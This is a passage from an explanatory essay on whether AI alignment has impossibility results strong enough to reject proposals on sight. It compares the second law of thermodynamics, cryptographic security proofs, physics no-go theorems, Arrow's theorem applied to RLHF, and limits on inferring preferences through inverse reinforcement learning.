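# Whether AI alignment has no-go results as strong as those of thermodynamics or cryptography

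## What backs quick rejection in physics and cryptography

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Researchers have proposed many ways of doing this, and finding the flaw in each one takes time and close reading. Experts in two older fields avoid much of that work. Physicists reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying the drawings, and cryptographers distrust a home-made cipher before analysing it. It is an open question whether alignment has any result that would justify rejecting a proposal as quickly, although some alignment researchers already compare schemes they think hopeless to perpetual motion.

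A crank filter is a rule for rejecting a proposal from its claim alone, without examining its details. In alignment, a typical proposal claims that some procedure will find the right reward function or produce a policy with some safe property. A reward function scores states or actions by how good they are for an agent, as when a chess program receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation; for a thermostat it might be "heat below 19 degrees, otherwise do nothing". Developers often write or learn a reward function and then train a system until its policy scores well, which causes problems when the scores do not match what the developers meant. To reject an alignment proposal from its claim alone, one would want a no-go theorem (a proof that nothing satisfying certain stated premises can reach a stated goal) or something comparably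 strong.

Quick rejection in physics and cryptography does not always rest on a theorem. Physicists rely on measured laws, while cryptographers rely partly on proofs that start from an unproved assumption and partly on a long record of broken ciphers.

### Why the design of a perpetual-motion machine does not matter

The first law of thermodynamics is that energy cannot be created or destroyed. The change in a system's internal energy therefore equals the heat that flows in minus the work the system does, or ΔU = Q − W. An engine that runs in a cycle returns to its starting state, so over one cycle ΔU is zero and the work it delivers equals the net heat it takes in. An engine that delivered work with no energy input would violate the first law.

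Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts fit what an observer can see from outside. Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, so no engine running in a cycle can draw heat from a single source and turn all of it into work. A ship powered only by the ocean's heat would satisfy the first law, since the water would cool as it gave up energy, but it would violate the second.

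The overbalanced wheel is one of the oldest designs for perpetual motion. The Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a version in the 12th century, and inventors have proposed others ever since. Weights hang from the rim on pivoted arms, which swing outwards on the descending side and fold in towards the axle on the ascending side. A weight further from the axle exerts more torque (turning force), so the descending side seems certain to keep the wheel turning forever.

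One can refute a particular wheel by counting its weights. At any moment fewer weights hang on the far-flung side than on the folded side, and the torques balance. But if the next inventor changes the arms, or replaces the weights with rolling balls or mercury in tubes, somebody has to count again. A shorter argument covers every version. When a mass m moves from height h₁ to height h₂, gravity does work mg(h₁ − h₂) on it, whatever path it takes, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After one full turn each weight is back at its starting height, so gravity's net work on it is zero. For a 1 kg weight on a wheel 2 metres high, gravity supplies 19.6 joules on the way down, and lifting the weight back up takes 19.6 joules, however far out it swung. The total over all the weights is also zero, and friction then makes the wheel lose energy.

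That argument doesn't depend on the number of weights or the shape of the arms, so a physicist doesn't need to look at them. Its only premises are that gravity's work depends on height alone and that the wheel returns to its starting position. A similar argument covers machines built from permanent magnets. John Wilkins, Bishop of Chester, described one by 1670. In his design, a magnet at the top of a ramp pulls an iron ball up, the ball drops through a hole near the top and rolls back down underneath, and a flap at the bottom lets it onto the ramp again. The machine fails because any magnet that can pull the ball up the ramp will also keep it from falling through the hole.

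The laws of thermodynamics rule out a sealed machine that does work forever, but they allow a machine that runs on an energy source an observer has overlooked. In the 1760s James Cox and John Joseph Merlin built a clock that never needed winding, and Cox advertised it as a true perpetual motion machine. It ran on changes in atmospheric pressure, which moved the mercury in a barometer and so wound the mechanism. The clock worked, but Cox's claim was false because the energy came from outside the clock.

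### The Carnot limit and the odds of an exception

The second law also limits the efficiency of heat engines. A heat engine takes heat Qh from a hot body at temperature Th, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest, Qc, to a cold body at temperature Tc. Both temperatures are in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. When heat Q leaves a body at temperature T, the body's entropy falls by Q/T, and when heat Q arrives, its entropy rises by the same amount. Total entropy cannot fall, so Qc/Tc must be at least Qh/Th. The engine's efficiency is the work divided by the heat taken in, which is 1 − Qc/Qh, so it can be at most 1 − Tc/Th. This maximum is called the Carnot limit, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who argued in 1824 that some such limit must exist.

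For an engine that runs between 600 K and 300 K, the efficiency limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50 per cent. Suppose an inventor claims 60 per cent. For every 1,200 joules the engine draws, the hot side loses 1,200/600 = 2 joules per kelvin of entropy. At 60 per cent efficiency the engine releases only 480 joules, so the cold side gains 480/300 = 1.6 joules per kelvin. Total entropy would fall by 0.4 joules per kelvin, which the second law forbids, so the claim is false whatever the engine's design. A claim of 45 per cent is within the limit, though that is no evidence that the engine works. The limit does not apply to a fuel cell that turns 60 per cent of its fuel's chemical energy into electricity, because a fuel cell does not run on heat flowing between two temperatures.

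The second law describes what large numbers of molecules will almost certainly do, so it has exceptions. By chance, the molecules may briefly move in a way that lowers entropy. The probability of a drop of size ΔS is about e^(−ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, a drop of one billionth of a joule per kelvin corresponds to turning about 300 billionths of a joule of heat into work, roughly enough to lift a fine grain of sand by one metre. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by k gives roughly 7 × 10¹³, so the probability of this drop is about e^(−7×10¹³), a decimal that begins with some thirty trillion zeros after the point.

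By the same formula, drops in entropy are likely enough to observe in very small systems. A drop of 3k has a probability of around 5 per cent. In 2002 Denis Evans and colleagues in Australia dragged a microscopic bead through water with a laser and recorded stretches, lasting up to about two seconds, in which entropy fell. Nobody can run an engine on these drops, because entropy rises on average over longer periods. Physicists can calculate the size of such exceptions, which are far too small to power any machine an inventor would want to build.

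### What supports the laws

Part of the support for conservation of energy and the second law is that physicists can derive them from deeper premises. In 1915 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws follow from symmetries, and conservation of energy follows from the laws of physics staying the same over time. Astronomers check that premise by comparing light from ancient, distant stars with light from nearby ones, and they find that the physics has stayed substantially the same over billions of years. Physicists can derive the second law from the statistics of large numbers of particles, but they need a further premise about the state in which the system, or the universe, began, and they still argue about how to justify it. Both laws therefore depend on premises about the world that might in principle be wrong.

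Two centuries of measurement make those premises hard to doubt. Engineers have built enormous numbers of steam engines, turbines and refrigerators since Carnot's time, and every one of them would have shown a violation if violations were possible.

Physicists have also tried to break the second law, with better ideas than most inventors have. In 1900 Gabriel Lippmann discussed a device later known as the Brownian ratchet. Gas molecules strike a tiny paddle wheel at random, and a toothed wheel with a catch lets the axle turn in only one direction, so the random motion seems to wind up a weight. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski adequately explained why it fails. The catch is as small and as warm as the paddle, so it jiggles open by itself and lets the wheel slip back. During the twelve years in between, physicists did not believe the ratchet would work, even though they could not say exactly where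 it failed. A crank filter is meant to allow this kind of rejection before anyone has found the flaw. Smoluchowski's explanation confirmed that they were right, and the same has happened with every such device so far.

### How an academy and a patent office have used the filter

Institutions began rejecting perpetual motion proposals unread before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics. The Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris did so in 1775, half a century before Carnot and about 75 years before physicists had both laws in recognisable form. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, traces the decision to the session of 3 May. According to the minute, the members asked whether to go on examining papers on squaring the circle (constructing with ruler and compass a square of the same area as a given circle) and on some similar, unnamed subjects. Their resolution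 covers only squaring the circle, but Jacob counts perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle among the subjects the Academy barred.

The immediate cause was a paper by La Frainaye, valet to the duke of Orléans, who argued that π is 256/81. He defined the square root of a quantity as one eighth of it. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on circle-squaring since 1686. Only one of its published reasons was mathematical, namely that James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued against a related and more general construction. The Academy also said that, in its seventy years of experience, criticising false solutions had never persuaded the people who proposed them. It wanted to end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and it claimed that obsession with the problem had ruined families. Jacob discounts this last reason, having found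 only about ten unreasonable cases among some 150 authors.

The argument from experience is easier to believe. Jacques Mathulon, a physician in Lyon, promised before a notary to pay nearly three thousand gold coins to anyone who could prove his solution false. The academician François Nicole published the error in 1727. Mathulon remained unconvinced and paid only after a court ruled against him.

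In 1775 nobody had proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had taken a step towards a proof in 1768 by showing that π is irrational, but Jacob notes that this attracted little attention at the time, and Ferdinand Lindemann completed the argument only in 1882. For perpetual motion, the Academy relied on mechanics and a record of failures, but had no general law of energy. It turned out to be right about both, but a record of failures is weaker support than a law. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues wrongly reported to the same Academy that a stone villagers had seen fall at Lucé was ordinary rock struck by lightning. French scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky only after Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated another fall in 1803.

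The law that rules out perpetual motion came partly from an earlier refusal to believe in it. Carnot derived his limit on engine efficiency by arguing that a better engine would make perpetual motion possible, which he took to be absurd. Physicists later found independent support for his premise.

Patent law uses a milder filter than physicists do. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does not ordinarily require a working model to show that an invention operates, but its manual for examiners makes an exception for "cases involving perpetual motion". Under the USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, an invention that cannot do what its inventor claims lacks utility and cannot be patented. Past examples include a perpetual-motion machine and a cold-fusion process, but the USPTO adds that these examples are "fact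 specific and should not be applied as a per se rule". An examiner must explain each rejection, and the applicant may respond with evidence.

The Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), a ruling of the US appeals court that hears patent cases, shows how much this differs from rejecting a claim unread. Joseph Newman had applied in August 1980 for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". His device was a large magnet that turned inside or beside a very long coil of copper wire, powered by a pack of batteries. An examiner rejected the application, and the patent office's appeal board agreed in November 1982. Judge Jackson's trial ruling, *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), quotes the board's reasoning at length. The board reasoned that if the machine worked, its owner could feed some of the output back into the input and run it forever, which would violate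 either the first or the second law of thermodynamics. When an invention contradicts known scientific principles, the examiner need only point this out, and the applicant must then show either that there is no contradiction or that the principles are wrong. Newman argued that there was no contradiction because his device converted matter into energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. The board found no evidence that it did.

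Newman sued, and the filter nearly failed. The court appointed a special master, an outside expert who weighs evidence for a judge. Several test reports seemed to show that the device put out more energy than its batteries supplied. As the Federal Circuit recounts, the master was sceptical of Newman's theory but called the evidence for the prototype "overwhelming", and concluded that Newman should have his patent if he met the other legal requirements. Judge Jackson instead sent the application back to the patent office, and eventually had the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, test the device. Input exceeded output in all 77 of its measurements, with efficiency between 27 and 77 per cent. Newman's side objected that the laboratory had filtered out brief "back spikes" of current that might have been recharging the batteries. Jackson believed the laboratory,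 which had attributed the spikes to sparking contacts, and the appeals court affirmed his judgment in July 1989.

The case took almost nine years, and the tests confirmed what the board had concluded in 1982 from the claim and physical laws. The special master made the mistake that a crank filter is meant to prevent. He had no contrary measurements, and he gave more weight to a demonstration whose flaw he could not find than to the laws. Courts do, however, have reasons for hearing an applicant out that have little to do with physics.

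### What a cryptographic proof establishes

Cryptographers can reject one kind of security claim without taking any measurements. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that a cipher can have perfect secrecy, meaning that the encrypted text gives an eavesdropper no information about the message, only if there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can try every key on the intercepted text. If the key has 128 bits, she gets at most 2¹²⁸ candidate messages. A 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so she has ruled out nearly all of them. Anyone can therefore reject a vendor's claim of perfect secrecy for large files under a short key without examining the cipher. The theorem does not rule out short-key ciphers that an attacker could break in principle but lacks the computing power to break in practice.

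Almost all practical cryptographic schemes could be broken in principle, but doing so is thought to take more computation than any attacker has. Cryptographers argue for the security of these schemes by reduction. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could solve problem A could use the solution to solve problem B, so A is at least as hard as B. For a cryptographic scheme, A is breaking the scheme and B is a mathematical problem that specialists believe to be hard.

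One example is a digital signature scheme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed in the 1990s. It uses RSA, a system from 1977. The signer publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder after division by N. The RSA problem is to reverse this by finding, for a given N, e and random number y, the x whose e-th power leaves remainder y. The signer can do it because she knows the primes. To sign a message m, she applies a public hash function H, which scrambles m into a number below N. She then finds the signature, which is the number s whose e-th power leaves remainder H(m). Anyone can check it.

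Suppose a program can forge such signatures. It takes the public key, may request signatures on messages of its choice, and then produces a valid signature on a message for which it never requested one. Alice, who does not know the primes, wants to use the program to solve the RSA problem for a given y.

1. She runs the forging program on N and e, as if they were an ordinary signer's public key.
2. The program needs values of H. The proof treats H as a table of random numbers that Alice fills in as the program requests entries. For each message she picks a random r and enters the e-th power of r as the hash. The entry looks random, and Alice already holds the matching signature, namely r.
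3. For a single message, which she has picked by guesswork, she enters y instead. Since y is random as well, the program cannot tell the difference.
4. When the program requests signatures, Alice supplies the r values she has kept. If it requests a signature on the special message, she has none to give, and she starts again.
5. The program outputs its forgery s. If the forgery is for the special message, then the e-th power of s leaves remainder y, and s is the solution Alice was looking for.

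Alice succeeds only if she has guessed the right message. If the program deals with 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, her guess is right once in 2³⁰ runs on average. If each run of the forging program takes t steps, she therefore needs about 2³⁰ × t steps to solve the RSA problem. Suppose that solving it takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps for the chosen size of N. Then 2³⁰ × t must be at least 2¹²⁸, so t must be at least 2⁹⁸.

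The factor of 2³⁰ is the security loss, and it weakens the guarantee considerably. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but about ten thousand years for 2⁹⁸. The proof does not rule out a forgery that takes between 2⁹⁸ and 2¹²⁸ steps, although nobody has published one. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron improved the proof so that the loss depends roughly on the number of signatures the attacker obtains instead of the number of messages the attacker hashes. The owner of the key can limit the signatures, but not the hashing, which attackers do on their own computers.

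Anyone who claims an efficient, general method of forging these signatures is therefore also claiming an efficient method for solving the RSA problem, and a cryptographer can judge it as such before reading the details. The proof doesn't cover attacks that steal the key from the signer's computer or work it out from how long the computer takes to sign. It also doesn't cover weaknesses in the particular hash function in use, because it replaces that function with a random table.

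### The unproved part

The conclusion of a reduction depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved but much-tested belief that no efficient method solves a given problem. The hardness of the RSA problem is one such assumption. Proving it would also show that P differs from NP, resolving what has been the central open question of theoretical computer science since the early 1970s.

Cryptographers rely on a record of failed public attacks in place of a proof. The best-known way to solve the RSA problem is to factor N, and mathematicians have worked openly on factoring for decades, motivated by prizes and reputation. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. Keys in common use have 2,048 bits or more, and the computation required by the best published classical methods rises steeply with length.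 Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor quickly, so the assumption that factoring is hard applies only to ordinary computers.

Assumptions of this sort do sometimes fail, with little warning. SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves, an idea David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. In July 2022 the US standards institute NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new encryption standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered the key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani, from a part of mathematics that few cryptographers had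 looked at.

The attack broke the assumption under SIKE's security proof, not a step of the proof, and only in the special form SIKE needed. Users of SIKE had to publish the images of certain points under their secret map, and the attack exploits this extra information. It does not solve the more general problem of finding a map between two curves without that information. Even so, the break shows a risk in quick rejection. Before July 2022, a cryptographer could reasonably have dismissed, from the abstract alone, a paper claiming to break SIKE in an hour on one core. The assumption behind SIKE had only eleven years of attention from a fairly small community, whereas the second law of thermodynamics has stood since the middle of the 19th century and is supported by evidence from engines across the industrial world.

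### "Don't roll your own crypto"

Cryptography's best-known rule for quick rejection, "don't roll your own crypto," has no theorem behind it, not even a conditional one. Under this rule, programmers should not design their own ciphers or trust ciphers from people without a record in the field. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the case for it in a 1998 newsletter essay addressed to amateur cipher designers. He argued that anybody can devise a cipher that he himself cannot break, so the designer's own failure to break it is very weak evidence that it is secure. The evidence that counts is years of failed attacks by people who have broken other ciphers. He therefore advised newcomers to start by breaking existing designs and publishing the results.

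He also told a story, much like the Paris academicians' experience, about a cryptographer who kept breaking an amateur's cipher, only for the amateur to patch it and come back. Eventually the cryptographer laid three envelopes on the table, said that each held an attack on the latest version, and sent the amateur away with one of them to find the other two attacks himself.

The rule thus rests on a failure rate, which is high even among professionals. By cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's 2023 count, attacks had broken nearly half of the 69 designs in the first round of the NIST competition, most of them submitted by specialists. It is therefore reasonable to presume that an amateur's design will fail if no specialist has examined it. But that presumption is based on the designer and doesn't show that the cipher is weak, so it will sometimes lead people to reject a good design. In 1974 Ralph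 Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed in a computer security course that two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line everyone was listening to. His instructor did not see the point, and Merkle dropped the course. A journal then rejected his paper after an expert reviewer found it outside the mainstream of cryptographic thinking. The paper appeared in 1978, by which time public-key cryptography had become a field of its own.

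## How a no-go theorem binds and how past ones were evaded

According to Jacob, angle trisection was among the subjects that the Paris Academy barred. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. Greek geometers already had a method that works for every angle, but it needs two marks on the ruler. Wantzel's proof does not rule it out because the proof assumes an unmarked ruler. A mathematician can reject an amateur's trisection with an unmarked ruler without reading it, but somebody has to check one that uses a marked ruler.

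No-go theorems in physics are harder to interpret because their premises describe the world and may be false. According to Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021), such a theorem has a goal, such as a new type of theory, along with physical assumptions and the mathematical structures that express them. It also has a framework, the theory or model in which the proof takes place, and sometimes a well-confirmed background fact that the goal would violate. The proof shows that these parts cannot all be kept, but logic alone does not determine which one to give up. A physicist can abandon the goal, deny an assumption, use different mathematics or move to another framework.

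Physicists have often responded to a no-go theorem by abandoning the goal. Dardashti thinks they do this because the goal is the only part that nobody has established yet, while everything else looks like confirmed physics. He argues that this is usually a mistake, because a theorem shows a goal to be impossible only if all the other parts are certain, and they seldom are. In his view, a new no-go theorem is at first more useful as a list of places to look for a way round it than as proof that the goal is impossible. His evidence is a handful of famous theorems that physicists did get round, so it shows how this happens but not how often.

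### Von Neumann's proof and its additivity premise

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds facts about each particle that determine every result in advance, much as the motions of individual molecules determine the pressure of a gas. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

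One of von Neumann's premises was additivity, meaning that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages. In quantum mechanics this is true of any two quantities, even pairs that nobody can measure at the same time. Von Neumann also required it of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state each quantity has a single value, which is also its average, so the values themselves would have to add up.

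Von Neumann's premise requires the definite value of a sum of two quantities to equal the sum of their definite values. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, uses a single particle to show why this is impossible. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1, so the values for two perpendicular directions, x and y, can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. But quantum mechanics also treats "x-spin plus y-spin" as a quantity in its own right, and measuring it always gives +√2 or −√2, roughly 1.414 in size. No assignment of definite values satisfies the premise, and von Neumann concluded that there are no hidden variables.

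Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected to the premise. Measuring the sum of x-spin and y-spin takes a separate experiment, with the magnet at a third angle. There is no reason why the results of three different experiments should add up for an individual electron, although their averages must. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons whose sum always comes out as +1.414. Their x-spin is then +1 about 85 per cent of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.707, and the same goes for y-spin. The two averages add up to 1.414, even though a single electron's values, each +1 or −1, cannot.

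Bell also built a counterexample. He gave a particle one extra number between −½ and ½, which together with its quantum state fixes the result of every spin measurement. When averaged over that number, the results match the quantum predictions exactly. This was only a toy model, but David Bohm had published a much fuller hidden-variable theory in 1952.

The philosopher Grete Hermann had made Bell's objection in 1935, long before he did, but hardly anyone noticed. According to Mermin, many generations of graduate students were meanwhile "beaten into submission" by the supposed impossibility. Physicists used von Neumann's proof to screen out cranks, and in doing so they rejected a research programme that was possible.

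Some philosophers still defend von Neumann. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that additivity was his definition of a "sum" for quantities that cannot be measured together, so Bell was wrong to attack it as a claim about the world. On this reading, the proof excludes only theories whose underlying quantities behave like the measured ones. Bohm's theory is not excluded, because in it a particle in a closed box can be at rest until a momentum measurement sets it moving. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's premises already defines the sum, so additivity is a claim that one can deny. The argument continues, but neither reading rules out Bohm's theory, so neither supports the conclusion physicists drew for thirty years, that hidden-variable theories are impossible.

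### Better premises and narrower conclusions

Bell then proved a more famous theorem, published in 1964, whose premise is much harder to give up. The premise is that the result of a measurement does not depend on what somebody does to a distant particle at the same moment. If that is so, and if the hidden facts are independent of which measurements the experimenters choose, a certain combination of four correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments agree. Bell's theorem therefore rules out hidden-variable theories without influences at a distance, but not Bohm's theory, which has them.

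Some later theorems were less useful. In 2003 Anthony Leggett defined a class of theories that allow influences at a distance, and derived a limit that quantum mechanics violates. Some physicists took this as evidence against any theory in which particles have definite properties before measurement. Laudisa (2013), in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, objects that Leggett's premise about those properties is so strong that earlier theorems had already excluded it. Bohm's theory, which Laudisa considers the only serious hidden-variable theory, doesn't satisfy the premise, so Leggett's result doesn't rule it out. Laudisa concludes that such results have little significance, and that physicists should decide what quantum theory is about before asking what it excludes. Even for readers who don't accept his whole programme, the example shows that a theorem does little to narrow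 the options if it only rules out a position no serious researcher holds.

Whether a no-go theorem rules out a proposal also depends on the proposal's purpose. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) considers a result about three linked particles that many physicists rate as stronger than Bell's, since a single run of the experiment can in principle contradict any theory without influences at a distance. An engineer, however, might only want a classical machine that produces the same statistics, and can let its parts send each other signals. For measurements along the three standard axes, one part has to send another a single bit, stating whether it measured along y. The theorem is therefore almost no obstacle to the engineer, although it remains a serious one for somebody looking for a new theory of nature.

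### Coleman, Mandula and the premise nobody listed

A symmetry of a physical theory is a change that leaves its laws the same. Some symmetries involve space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same results if the apparatus is moved or turned. Other symmetries exchange types of particle, such as protons and neutrons, on which the strong nuclear force acts the same way. In the 1960s particle physicists hoped to find one larger symmetry that combined both kinds, because it could place particles with different spins in a single family. By 1964 they had a version that worked as long as they ignored relativity.

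In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved from five premises that spacetime and internal symmetries can coexist but cannot mix. One premise was that only finitely many types of particle exist below any given mass, and another was that particles scatter at almost all energies. They described a third as "both technical and ugly" and hoped somebody would weaken it. According to Dardashti, the theorem stopped most work on combining the two kinds of symmetry.

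Coleman and Mandula also took for granted a premise that was not on the list, that symmetries form a Lie algebra, and this was the premise that failed. Physicists build a continuous symmetry from very small transformations called generators. In a Lie algebra, the difference AB − BA, which measures how much the order of generators A and B matters, must itself be a combination of generators. A graded Lie algebra has additional generators that, when paired with each other, obey a rule about the sum AB + BA instead. These generators can turn a particle into one whose spin differs by a half, which mixes the two sorts of symmetry after all. Mathematicians had described graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, a decade before the theorem.

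Three groups arrived at supersymmetry between 1971 and 1974. None was trying to evade the Coleman–Mandula theorem, and none of their first papers mentions it. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow wanted to account for an asymmetry in the weak nuclear force, while Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov were trying to describe the neutrino. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a result from string theory, and noted the apparent conflict with the theorem only in a footnote to a later paper.

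The theorem still rules out mixing the symmetries within an ordinary Lie algebra, provided the listed premises hold. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved a version that allows for graded algebras, and supersymmetry is the only new type of mixing it permits. Experiments have found none of the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, so nobody knows whether it exists in nature. Dardashti argues that experiments may show that the mathematical structure a theorem assumes is too narrow, but they cannot show that no broader structure would work.

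### Arrow's theorem and people who disagree

The best-known no-go theorem about combining preferences applies quite directly to AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from an AI system. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the first system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each answer a single score even when people disagree, so RLHF has to combine their preferences.

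In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a common ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters hold.
- The common ranking is consistent, so that if A is at least level with B, and B with C, then A is at least level with C.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the common ranking puts A above B.
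- The common order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail.

Three people who rank three answers are enough to show the difficulty.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Two of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting yields no ranking.

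Switching to another rule doesn't help. Take any rule that meets Arrow's conditions and also treats all people alike and all answers alike. Every pair in the table splits two to one, and independence prevents the rule from considering anything else, so it must treat the three pairs the same way. If the larger side always wins, the result is a circle, and if the smaller side always wins, the circle is reversed. The rule must therefore count every two-to-one split as a tie. But if the rankings are ABC, BAC and ACB, A and B split two to one and tie, and so do B and C. Consistency then requires A and C to tie, although all three people prefer A to C. Arrow proved a harder and more general result, which allows the rule to favour some people or answers as long as it has no dictator.

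A reward model assigns numbers, so its ranking cannot be circular, and it must break some other condition. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in a 2023 paper that when the data come from people who disagree and the reward model cannot tell those people apart, RLHF in effect ranks answers by Borda count. Under this rule, an answer earns a point each time somebody prefers it to another answer. Suppose three people rank the answers ABC and two rank them BCA. B earns 7 points, A earns 6 and C earns 2, so B comes first although three of the five people prefer A. If the two people then switch to BAC, A earns 8 points and B earns 7. This violates independence, because the order of A and B has flipped although nobody changed their mind about those two.

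Several researchers have applied theorems of this kind to alignment. In 2018 Peter Eckersley argued, mostly from impossibility theorems about comparing populations, that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not maximise one precise objective. He suggested objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain or undecided, which means giving up the requirement of a complete ranking. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with Amartya Sen's theorem on the conflict between unanimous preferences and personal freedom. He concluded that no single voting rule can align a system with everybody by democratic means. Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2025) covers the more realistic case where developers sample only some people and some questions. Qiu proved impossibility theorems like Arrow's for this case, but also positive results on how well a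 decision based on the sample carries over to the whole population.

Mishra's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. He recommended that developers disclose the voting rule they use and build systems for particular groups of users, which would make little sense if the theorem made RLHF useless. But because of the theorem, readers can reject, without checking the details, a claim to have a method that combines any set of individual rankings into one reward function while meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

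One way out is to collect cardinal information, meaning how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their rankings but mark the answers out of ten. Ana gives A, B and C the marks 9, 8 and 1, Ben gives them 1, 9 and 5, and Chloe gives them 5, 4 and 6. The totals are 15, 21 and 12, so B comes first and there is no circle. The order of A and B also no longer depends on anybody's mark for C. But this adds the premise that Ana's 9 means the same as Ben's, which is difficult to check. People can also exaggerate their marks to get their way.

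A second way out is to restrict which rankings people hold. Suppose the answers differ only in length, and everybody has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. With an odd number of people, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. The rankings in the table above can't fit this pattern in any ordering of the answers, because the pattern requires that nobody rank the middle answer last, and every answer in the table is somebody's last choice. Preferences about length might fit the pattern, but preferences about how an AI system should discuss religion probably don't, since there is no single scale to put the answers on.

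Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, describe a public body in a similar position. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan the use of part of the Shoshone National Forest for an oil and gas lease. It had to consult an oil company, local industries and government units, which disagreed. The legally required environmental report put the possible plans in a natural order, so majority rule would work with an odd number of votes. Freeborn and colleagues also point out that the Forest Service didn't need a rule that met Arrow's conditions, because it only needed a plan that the parties would not challenge, and it could get one if they thought the procedure was fair.

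### Five questions to ask of a no-go result

The cases above suggest five questions for judging whether a result can work as a crank filter. The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists already use as one, shows what good answers look like.

1. Is the result exactly stated, and has somebody proved or measured it? The second law yields exact figures such as the Carnot limit, and it has both a derivation and a long record of measurements behind it.
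2. Do its premises hold of every system that a proposer could build? Coleman and Mandula's did not, because physicists were free to use another algebra. An inventor has no such freedom, since every available material obeys the second law. Even a fuel cell, which escapes the Carnot limit, does not escape the law itself.
3. Has anybody confirmed the premises independently? Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, writes that "no proof is ever better than its assumptions", and adds that nobody can fully verify that a mathematical description fits the world. Support still comes in degrees. Von Neumann had no evidence that values add up in individual hidden states, whereas every working engine and refrigerator is a test of the second law.
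4. Does the result deny what the proposer needs, or only a perfect guarantee? Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal voting rule, and people manage with imperfect ones. The second law's exceptions are too small to help an inventor.
5. Can one tell from a short description that a proposal falls under the result? For the second law the answer is usually yes. The claim that a sealed machine will do work forever is enough for a rejection, whereas with a clock like James Cox's somebody still has to look for an outside source of energy.

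## Proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Developers who cannot write down the reward function they want may try to learn it from people. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A system that correctly inferred what people want could look for new ways to achieve it. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but a system that only copies people cannot outperform them and has little guidance in situations nobody has demonstrated.

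Most IRL methods assume that people choose what is best for their goals, apart from random slips. But human errors are often systematic. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring bias. A method that assumes such choices reflect what people want will infer preferences that nobody has. Inferring both what people want and how they fall short of it seems better, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even with knowledge of everything a person would ever do.

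### Every reward function fits every policy

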